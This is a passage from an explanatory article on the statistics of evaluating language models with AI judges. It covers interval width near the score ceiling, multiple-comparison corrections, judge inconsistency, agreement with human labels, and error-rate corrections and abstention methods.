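MT-Bench's ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with Chatbot Arena's. The order of its average scores was mostly right, but the intervals around them were too wide to support most individual comparisons.

The 87.4% separability depends on the 20 models compared as well as on the benchmark, and those models' scores ranged from about 9% to 83%. The eight models in the Qwen3 report score between 91.7% and 96.4%. If these scores were plain win rates on 500 prompts, the normal intervals would separate four of the 28 pairs, or 14%. Counting all 1,000 verdicts as independent would raise this to 11 pairs. The benchmark separated most pairs of models in 2024, but it would do little better than MT-Bench with the leading models of a year later.

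Requiring that intervals don't overlap is stricter than testing the gap at the 5% level. If two models have the same standard error, the gap must exceed 3.92 standard errors before the intervals separate. An unpaired test requires 2.77, and a paired test requires 1.96 if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. In the 805-prompt example, A's interval runs from 93.5% to 96.5% and B's from 91.3% to 94.8%. These intervals overlap, but the gap is significant with 24 shared losses. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two models are equally good.

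LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software package behind its leaderboards, now calculates intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap, which contributes to a more than thirtyfold gain in speed. It also reweights the data to treat models with few votes fairly. In an example with about 140,000 votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points and an interval of 6.5 points either way. An earlier preview of the same model is second with 1,098, but its interval is 16 points either way because the estimate is based on less evidence. The leader's interval lies just above those of the other nine models in the top ten, while the interval for o3, in fourth place, overlaps with that of the second-place model.

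A 95% win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts gives a model's strength only to within about 55 Elo points either way. Arena has far more data and pairs evenly matched models more often, which makes each vote more informative. But each vote compares only two models on a single prompt, so paired tests of all the models on the same prompts aren't possible.

### Many models at once

A leaderboard with 22 models has 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, about 12 pairs would appear to differ.

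The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 231 pairs, a gap must then exceed 3.7 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the example with 24 shared losses, that is 3.2 points instead of 1.7, so A's two-point lead is no longer significant. Comparing one particular model with each of the others takes only 21 tests, so a gap of 2.6 points is enough. No correction is needed if the only question from the start was whether A beats B.

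Holm's method is somewhat less strict. It tests the results in order, from the strongest evidence to the weakest, and relaxes the threshold after each one that passes. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies it to every ordered pair of models and converts the results into a range of possible ranks for each model. If three of 22 models are demonstrably better than a given model and ten are demonstrably worse, its rank lies between 4 and 12. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair statistically unresolved when neither model is demonstrably better. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains why such ranges hold for all models at once. If every interval for a pairwise gap contains the true gap, every ordering derived from those intervals is correct.

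Near the ceiling, these ranges would often cover most of the leading group. They are less satisfying than a ranking from 1 to 22, but they describe the evidence fairly.

Publishing only the best of several attempts causes a related problem, which a leaderboard can't correct for because it doesn't show the other attempts. Suppose a developer evaluates ten versions of a model, each with a true win rate of 95%, and publishes the highest score. If the versions' errors on 805 prompts were independent, that score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. The versions answer the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and the excess is probably somewhat smaller, but it could still be larger than the gap to the next model.

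### Asking the same judge again

*The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge contradicts itself. The study used 29 questions from ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Yagubyan chose pairs close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times, with the order of the answers randomised. The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one.

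| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The mean is a poor summary because most verdicts were stable and a minority were close to random. (A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.) The order was randomised, so some flips reflect position bias rather than randomness in the judge.

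Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated verdicts should be identical. Some still flipped, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request.

Based on the flip rates published for GPT-4o mini, the score on 100 such questions would typically land about three points from its long-run average. On 805 questions, it would land about one point away. Yagubyan concludes that a benchmark of 100 such questions would contain about 14 wrong outcomes per run, enough to reverse rankings when models are up to 10 points apart. This overstates the danger, because flips in opposite directions cancel.

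Repeating the judgments can change scores even less on a real benchmark, where many comparisons are less close. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers on Arena-Hard three times at temperature 0. The scores were 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%, and the interval around such a score was about two points either way. But even small variation matters when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, had GPT-4o mini repeat its judgments ten times on 200 cases per task. The uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

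Repeated voting made the verdict on each question more stable. A single verdict in Yagubyan's study matched the most common of the 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Three votes were enough to reach 90%, and 11 were enough to reach 95%. On the 15 questions where at least a tenth of the verdicts flipped, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%.

A judge can give the same verdict consistently and still be wrong. The two judges' most common verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions, and more votes from each wouldn't resolve the other seven. In a test on ten questions, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) separated this effect from randomness by giving each case to a judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. Rewording changed verdicts more than repetition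 did, especially when the judge rated answers instead of choosing between them.

Lowering the temperature can make a judge look more reliable than it is, because repeating the same call doesn't reveal how much the verdict depends on the wording of the instructions. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers with 48 wordings of the instructions, in both orders. At temperature 1, two verdicts on the same pair with the same wording and order differed 35% of the time. At temperature 0, they differed less than 1% of the time, but the variation between wordings was nearly five times as large. A wording that made the judge slightly favour one answer at temperature 1 made it choose that answer every time at temperature 0.

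### More verdicts or more prompts?

With K answers per prompt and R verdicts on each answer, the uncertainty of a win rate has three parts:

variance = (V_prompt + V_answer/K + V_judge/(K·R)) / n.

V_prompt is the variance from differences between prompts, V_answer is the variance from the model's sampling, and V_judge is the variance from the judge's randomness. Asking the judge again increases R and reduces only the judge's contribution, while adding prompts reduces all three contributions.

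The model from earlier always beats the reference on 90% of prompts and has an even chance on the rest. If the judge causes all of the randomness, one verdict on each of 805 prompts gives a standard error of 0.77 points. Ten verdicts per prompt lower it to 0.56, and more verdicts on the same prompts cannot bring it below 0.53. Spreading the same 8,050 verdicts over 8,050 different prompts would lower it to 0.24. If some of the randomness comes from the model's answers instead, judging the same answers repeatedly helps even less.

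Repetition is more useful for comparing two similar models, because the effect of difficult prompts largely cancels out of the gap. Wang found that the models' randomness usually adds more noise to such a gap than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, averaging over many answers cut the paired standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2. So when new prompts are hard to get, it makes sense to collect several answers per prompt and have the judge assess each one once, which averages over the judge's randomness as well as the model's.

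When a judge gives several verdicts on the same answers, averaging them is better than taking a majority vote, which counts a 6–5 split as the same full win as 11–0. AlpacaEval 2 gets a similar average from a single call by recording the judge's token probabilities. This largely removes the judge's sampling noise, but the judge has to give its verdict without writing out its reasoning.

### How few votes can decide first place?

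Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of comparisons whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each comparison affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and fitted the Bradley–Terry model again. Refitting the model verified every change they report, but removing a smaller set of comparisons may also change the top of the ranking.

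| Data | Who judged | Comparisons | Removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 |
| MT-Bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 |
| NBA basketball games | – | 109,892 | 17 |

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, one GPT-4 Turbo preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another GPT-4 Turbo preview. Such upsets have a large influence because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them very low probabilities. Rankings based on bootstrap intervals were also sensitive to removing comparisons, and in some datasets a sole leader lost that status after only a few were removed.

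Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also has only six models, so its top two may be further apart. Verdicts from people and from AI judges were about equally fragile.

These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The tiny percentages also partly reflect the size of the datasets. In a direct match with 10,000 votes, a lead of 196 votes is just statistically significant, so removing 2% of the data can erase it. With a million votes, removing 0.2% can erase an equally significant lead. But when two votes out of 57,477 decide first place, the two models are practically tied.

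On a benchmark with a fixed reference and plain wins and losses, the same check needs only subtraction. In the 805-prompt example, A has 16 more wins than B, so removing 16 prompts that A won and B lost would make them equal. Removing about two such prompts would erase Xwin-LM's lead over GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

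## How well do judges hold up when people check them?

Suppose people prefer a model's answers to the reference's on 95% of prompts. A judge that always picks the model's answer would agree with people on 95% of these comparisons. But it would give every model a win rate of 100%, so it couldn't rank them. When win rates are near the ceiling, high agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a judge is any good.

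Researchers test judges at two levels. They measure agreement on single comparisons, and they check whether the judge's verdicts rank models in the same order as human votes do. For single comparisons, many report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0 for the judge that always picks the model, because its 95% agreement is exactly the rate expected by chance.

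### Good verdicts and good rankings

A judge that is often wrong on single comparisons can still rank models correctly if its errors are random. Suppose a judge picks the answer that people prefer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A model that people prefer to the reference on 80% of prompts then gets a win rate of 62%, and a model that people prefer on 60% gets 54%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, but with enough prompts the judge still ranks the two models in the right order.

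A judge can also agree with people on almost every prompt and still rank two models in the wrong order, especially near the ceiling. This is because a few errors that favor one model can distort a ranking more than many random errors. Suppose people prefer model X over a baseline on 475 of 500 prompts and model Y on 470. The judge disagrees with people on only ten prompts per model, which is 98% agreement. If all ten errors hurt X and all ten help Y, the judge gives X 465 wins and Y 480, reversing their order.

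Gao and colleagues ranked the same judges in two ways: by accuracy on single comparisons, and by how well the resulting model rankings matched the human ranking. The two orders differed substantially, even though the prompts and models were the same. *JuStRank* (2025) showed a similar divergence for 48 judge set-ups, according to Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026).

Pairs that are easy to order also inflate rank correlations. If a judge puts five tiers of four models in the right order but ranks the models within each tier at random, its ranking of the 20 models still has, on average, a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the true one and a Kendall's τ of 0.84. Length-controlled AlpacaEval could therefore misorder many closely matched models despite its 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena.

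Human votes can't always separate close competitors either, which could partly explain why the full tournaments run by Don-Yehiya and colleagues agreed poorly with Arena (τ of 0.33 to 0.51). This limit doesn't explain the drop in agreement that Gao and colleagues found among close competitors, because the study kept only pairs of models whose Arena confidence intervals didn't overlap.

### The figures from 2023

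AI judges owe much of their early credibility to two comparisons with people:

| Data | GPT-4 agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, with ties | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| AlpacaEval | 69% | 66% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often (66%) than people agreed with each other (63%). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as evidence that human labels are unreliable.

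The figures don't show that GPT-4 judged better than a person. If each person sides with the majority with probability r, two people agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 81% implies an r of about 0.89, so a judge that always chose the answer most people prefer would match a single person about 89% of the time, or less often if r varies between prompts. A judge can therefore exceed the human–human figure by being less erratic than one person, and its remaining errors may still favour particular models.

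The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) formalizes this kind of comparison. It omits each annotator in turn and checks whether the AI judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted person did, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

### Five judges and the same votes

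Han and Kim tested five recent judges at both levels on the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025. The votes covered nine models, which formed 33 pairs with at least about a hundred comparisons each in the original sample. Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

The votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 of the 33 pairs. The last column of the table shows how many of these pairs also had a significant winner according to the judge, and how often the two winners matched.

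| Judge | κ with votes | Kendall's τ with the human ranking | Same winner as the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The kappas probably understate how good the judges are. The sample left out comparisons that voters had called a tie, so every tie from a judge (12% to 22% of its verdicts) counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only one voter. Even so, Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the models almost as people did, as one would expect if most of their disagreements cancel out.

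However, changing the judge changed the ranking. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The two most expensive judges, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. They may give more weight to correctness than voters do, but the study didn't test this. Luna may have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

Luna failed to identify the voters' winner reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Haiku and Flash-Lite identified it reliably on 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair, while eight pairs took 50 or more human votes.

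Without human labels, a developer might repeat the evaluation with a judge from another company. Checking Luna's results against Haiku's helped filter out Luna's errors. When both judges found the same significant winner, it matched the voters' winner in seven of eight cases, but this method left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite added nothing, because the two judges were wrong about the same pair. A majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78, lower than that of the best single judges.

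Agreement with people also depends on the task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, reports that Spearman correlations between AI judges and human panels are typically no higher than 0.35. It concludes that AI judges shouldn't replace expert review of such ideas.

### Judges agree with each other more than with people

Agreement among several judges would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with 5,003 judgments from seven public datasets. The judges rated one text at a time on criteria such as grammar or relevance, rather than comparing two answers.

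The table covers the parts of the data with graded scales. Three of the four judges are language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the fourth is Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. The numbers are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

| Material | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
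| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies based on given facts | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in a given persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In every row, the judges agree more with each other than with the human labels. But in four of the six rows with a human comparison, they match the labels better than one rater matches the others. Their one clear failure is on the essays, which they graded far more strictly than the raters did.

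The judges also make the same mistakes. The researchers picked the 84 wrong ratings in which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 96% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated them 95% of the time. But in 62 of the 72 cases where several people had rated the text, they had disagreed with each other, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings.

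The same ambiguity affects pairwise comparisons. In Han and Kim's data, the three cheapest judges all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements with the voter were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. The judges could share a bias, or the voter could have made an odd choice. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena's team in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from 2026. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

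In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 AI judges grade the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules, a correct answer and the candidate's answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.77 within a panel of three leading models and only 0.36 among the examiners.

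The whole difference came from one question. The examiners and the AI panel both reached an alpha of 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions. The examiners' alpha on the five answers to this one was −0.34, which means their agreement was worse than chance. The grading rules don't specify how to score an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

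Of the 26 AI judges, 22 graded these answers roughly as the two lenient examiners did, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and not consistently. The judges' high agreement therefore obscured a dispute about the rules. Three examiners are too few to show whether most examiners would read the rules leniently. A judge that grades like the lenient pair could still pass the alternative annotator test, because it would match the remaining examiners about as well as most of them match each other.

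There are only three disputed answers, so the study can't show how often such disputes arise. It does show how choosing the judge that agrees best with a human panel can favour one side of a dispute.

### Checks without human labels

Feng and colleagues avoid human labels by testing whether a judge contradicts itself. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, for 30 verdicts. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the verdict depends on the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of the six answers.

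Six models of very different strength wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard version. The share of pairs where the verdict depended on the order of the answers was higher in the hard version, rising from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5 Chat.

Most of the inconsistency comes from order effects rather than circular preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.08 changes per hard question, at least 3.75 of them to fix pairs whose verdicts depended on order. Having the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair reduced the two measures by 16% and 11%.

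Contradictory verdicts can't all be right, so the number that must change to remove the contradictions is a lower limit on the number of errors, but it doesn't set an upper limit. A judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, whether the order of the answers is swapped or it compares a whole set of answers of different lengths, so it gets a perfect score on both measures. This test can't detect a shared bias either.

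Across the 13 judges, inconsistency predicted errors on questions with known correct preferences, with Spearman correlations of 0.88 to 0.89. But the judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a high correlation is easy to get when judges differ so much in ability. The test costs less than $7 per judge and is useful for rejecting bad judges, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two good judges to trust.

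Feng and colleagues also gave 50 questions from each version to 20 graduate students. The verdicts changed with the order on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures measure how often people disagreed with each other, although the study presents them as evidence of human inconsistency. The AI judges' figures measure how often each judge disagreed with itself.

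### Correcting the win rate

If human labels are available for some of the comparisons, they can also correct the judge's win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the model's wins, according to people, that the judge also counts as wins.
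- **Specificity** is the share of the model's losses, according to people, that the judge also counts as losses.

The judge's observed wins are the real wins it recognises plus the real losses it mistakes for wins:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true win rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula requires the two rates to add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge is equally likely to declare a win whether the model won or lost, so its verdicts contain no information.

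The correction can reverse a ranking. In one example, the judge often prefers Model A's answers because of their style, even when people prefer the reference.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 95% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Corrected win rate | 93.8% | 95.1% |

On 1,000 prompts, people would prefer A's answer about 938 times. The judge counts 919 of these as wins, but also wrongly counts 31 of A's 62 losses as wins, giving A a total of 950. People would prefer B's answer 951 times. The judge counts 923 of these as wins and wrongly adds only seven of B's losses, giving B a total of 930.

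The reversal appears only because the judge's error rates differ between A and B. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models, the correction would stretch or shift both scores in the same way and keep their order. With B's rates, A's 95% would become 97.6%. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that when scores have two levels, a judge that behaves the same way towards all models gives enough information to rank them. The result doesn't extend to three or more levels, and Arena-Hard's verdicts have five.

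AI judges don't treat all models alike. In Han and Kim's data, Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than voters did and Mistral's 12.5 points lower. A developer who measures a judge's error rates on last year's models and applies those rates to a new one could therefore miss the kind of bias that reorders a leaderboard.

### Too few losses

Measuring specificity for each model is hard near the ceiling because specificity depends only on losses, which are rare there. If people label 200 of model A's comparisons, they will find about 12 losses. If the judge gets six of these right, the estimated specificity is 0.50, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. Over that range, A's corrected win rate goes from 87% to 96%.

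Sensitivity has a much narrower interval because it is estimated from about 188 wins. But an error of one point in A's sensitivity moves the corrected win rate by about two points, so sensitivity adds as much uncertainty as specificity does. With 200 labels per model and 805 judge verdicts, the gap of 1.4 points between A and B has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the reversal in the table would be far from significant.

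Here the correction removes the bias, but even with unlimited judge verdicts, it would take about 4,000 human labels per model for a gap of that size to reach 1.96 standard errors. Ignoring the judge and counting how often people prefer each model would take only about 2,100.

Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for its corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must exceed about 0.85 at a true win rate of 50%. By their formula, a true win rate of 95% requires about 0.96. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough at any win rate. On AlpacaEval's human labels, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for at least some win rates.

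The researchers also propose choosing the mix of labels to shorten the interval. For model A, their rule would make about a fifth of the labels losses, instead of the 6% that random sampling gives. People would still have to label more than 600 comparisons to find 40 losses. Labelling only the comparisons that the judge called losses wouldn't solve this, because the sample would leave out every real loss that the judge missed, and the judge's specificity would appear to be 100%.

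Their own test used human votes for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. For each model, they used a random tenth of the labelled comparisons to estimate the two rates and the rest to measure the win rate, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the runs, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The true win rates ranged from 21% to 85%, so none of the models was near the ceiling.

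A less biased score doesn't always give a better ranking. The next table shows how often the six models came out in exactly the right order.

| Judge | Comparisons used to estimate error rates | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped with the two judges that ranked the models badly. With GPT-4.1, whose raw ranking was usually right, it added more noise than it removed until the researchers used more labels.

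### Modelling the gap between people and judges

Using a single sensitivity and specificity per model still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of that model's answers. If a judge overrates long answers, its specificity will be lower for a model's long answers than for its short ones. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for such groups, but that leaves even fewer losses in each group.

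Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a regression instead. Their model, Bridge, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying preference, but that the judge stretches it and adds its own reactions to features such as length or tone:

judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

For plain wins and losses, the judge's score is the log-odds it assigns to the model's answer. People's scores can't be observed, so the researchers rearrange the equation and fit it to human verdicts. The fit estimates how much the judge exaggerates (β) and how differently from people it reacts to each feature (the γ's). It also gives a significance test for each γ.

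Suppose β is 2 and a long answer adds 0.3 to the judge's log-odds beyond its effect on people. If the judge gives a long answer a 95% chance of winning, its log-odds are 2.94. The estimated log-odds for people are (2.94 − 0.3) / 2, or 1.32, which is a 79% chance. Most of the drop from 95% to 79% comes from correcting the judge's overconfidence rather than its bias toward long answers.

The researchers tested Bridge with six judges on Chatbot Arena and on BigGen Bench, a collection of graded answers. Predictions of human judgments became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning the predicted probabilities came closer to the actual frequencies. Rescaling the judge's scores improved the predictions even without any features. Unlike style control, Bridge removes only the judge's excess reaction to a feature and leaves the tastes that people share. However, it can miss a bias if nobody included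 the relevant feature.

### What do the human labels measure?

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state that this assumes either that people don't disagree or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements. The assumption matters a great deal when win rates are near the ceiling.

Suppose most people would prefer a model's answer on 95% of prompts, but each voter disagrees with the majority 10% of the time. The model then wins 86% of the votes, and in about two thirds of the votes it loses, the majority would have chosen it. A judge that always sides with the majority would give the model a 95% win rate, but it would agree with only 32% of the votes the model lost, a specificity of 0.32. The correction would then lower the judge's 95% to 86%.

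Both numbers are correct, since the model wins 95% of prompts by majority preference and 86% of individual votes. A corrected win rate should specify which of the two it estimates. Taking the majority of three votes per prompt would cut the voters' error rate from 10% to 2.8% if their errors were independent, but even then about a third of the recorded losses would be false.

More votes don't correct errors that voters share. If voters and the judge both like confident, well-formatted answers, the judge's sensitivity and specificity can look excellent even when the voters and the judge prefer the wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch found human labels that depended heavily on something other than the stated criteria. On the long answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68% of the labels. The AI judges matched 65% to 72%, and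 none was significantly better than the rule.

Experts can catch errors that a crowd misses, but they are slower and there are fewer of them. Feng and colleagues' graduate students took an average of 7.3 minutes per easy comparison and 10.4 minutes per hard one. At those speeds, the 600 labels needed to find 40 losses for one model would take about 70 to 100 hours. Experts may also disagree for good reasons, as the Thai examiners show, and averaging scores of 2 and 7 doesn't settle what the rules require.

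The right standard for checking a judge depends on what the win rate is for. Crowd votes work for predicting which chatbot the public will like, but expert labels or checks against known facts make more sense for medical or legal advice. Arena itself introduced a leaderboard in July 2026 that considers factual accuracy as well as votes.

### Letting the judge abstain

One can accept only the judge's verdicts that are likely to match people's, instead of correcting all of them afterwards. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge abstain when its uncertainty is above a cut-off, which is set to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit.

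The method measures uncertainty by averaging the judge's probabilities across both answer orders. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60%. The method accepts a verdict only if this average is far enough from 50%, so it usually abstains when the judge confidently picks a different answer in each order.

Human labels determine the cut-off. For an error limit of α, the method looks for the loosest cut-off at which the labelled comparisons satisfy

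errors − α × accepted verdicts ≤ −1.

With a 10% limit, a cut-off that lets through five errors must let through at least 60 verdicts in total. The −1 is a safety margin for the next comparison, which has no label. If no cut-off qualifies, the judge abstains on every comparison.

One study tested four open-weight judges on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. It used half of the comparisons to set the cut-off and half to test it, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. With the error rate limited to 10%, the average was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit.

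The guarantee requires the labelled and new comparisons to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of prompts and models. A new model with an unfamiliar style can break this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the error rate for a particular model may exceed the limit.

A win rate requires a verdict on every prompt, and the prompts on which a judge abstains are not typical. Suppose the judge gives a verdict on 705 of 805 comparisons and the model wins 690 of them, or 97.9%. If people judge the other 100 and the model wins 70, its overall win rate is 94.4%. Reporting only the judge's verdicts would overstate the win rate by 3.5 points. Letting a judge abstain is therefore most useful for deciding which comparisons to send to people.

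Near the ceiling, the error limit must also be much stricter than 10%. When people prefer the model on 95% of prompts, a judge that always picks the model is wrong only 5% of the time, so it can meet a 10% limit without ever abstaining. It would also pass separate limits for declared wins and declared losses, because it never declares a loss. To detect such a judge, people have to label enough of the model's real losses to see that the judge misses all of them.
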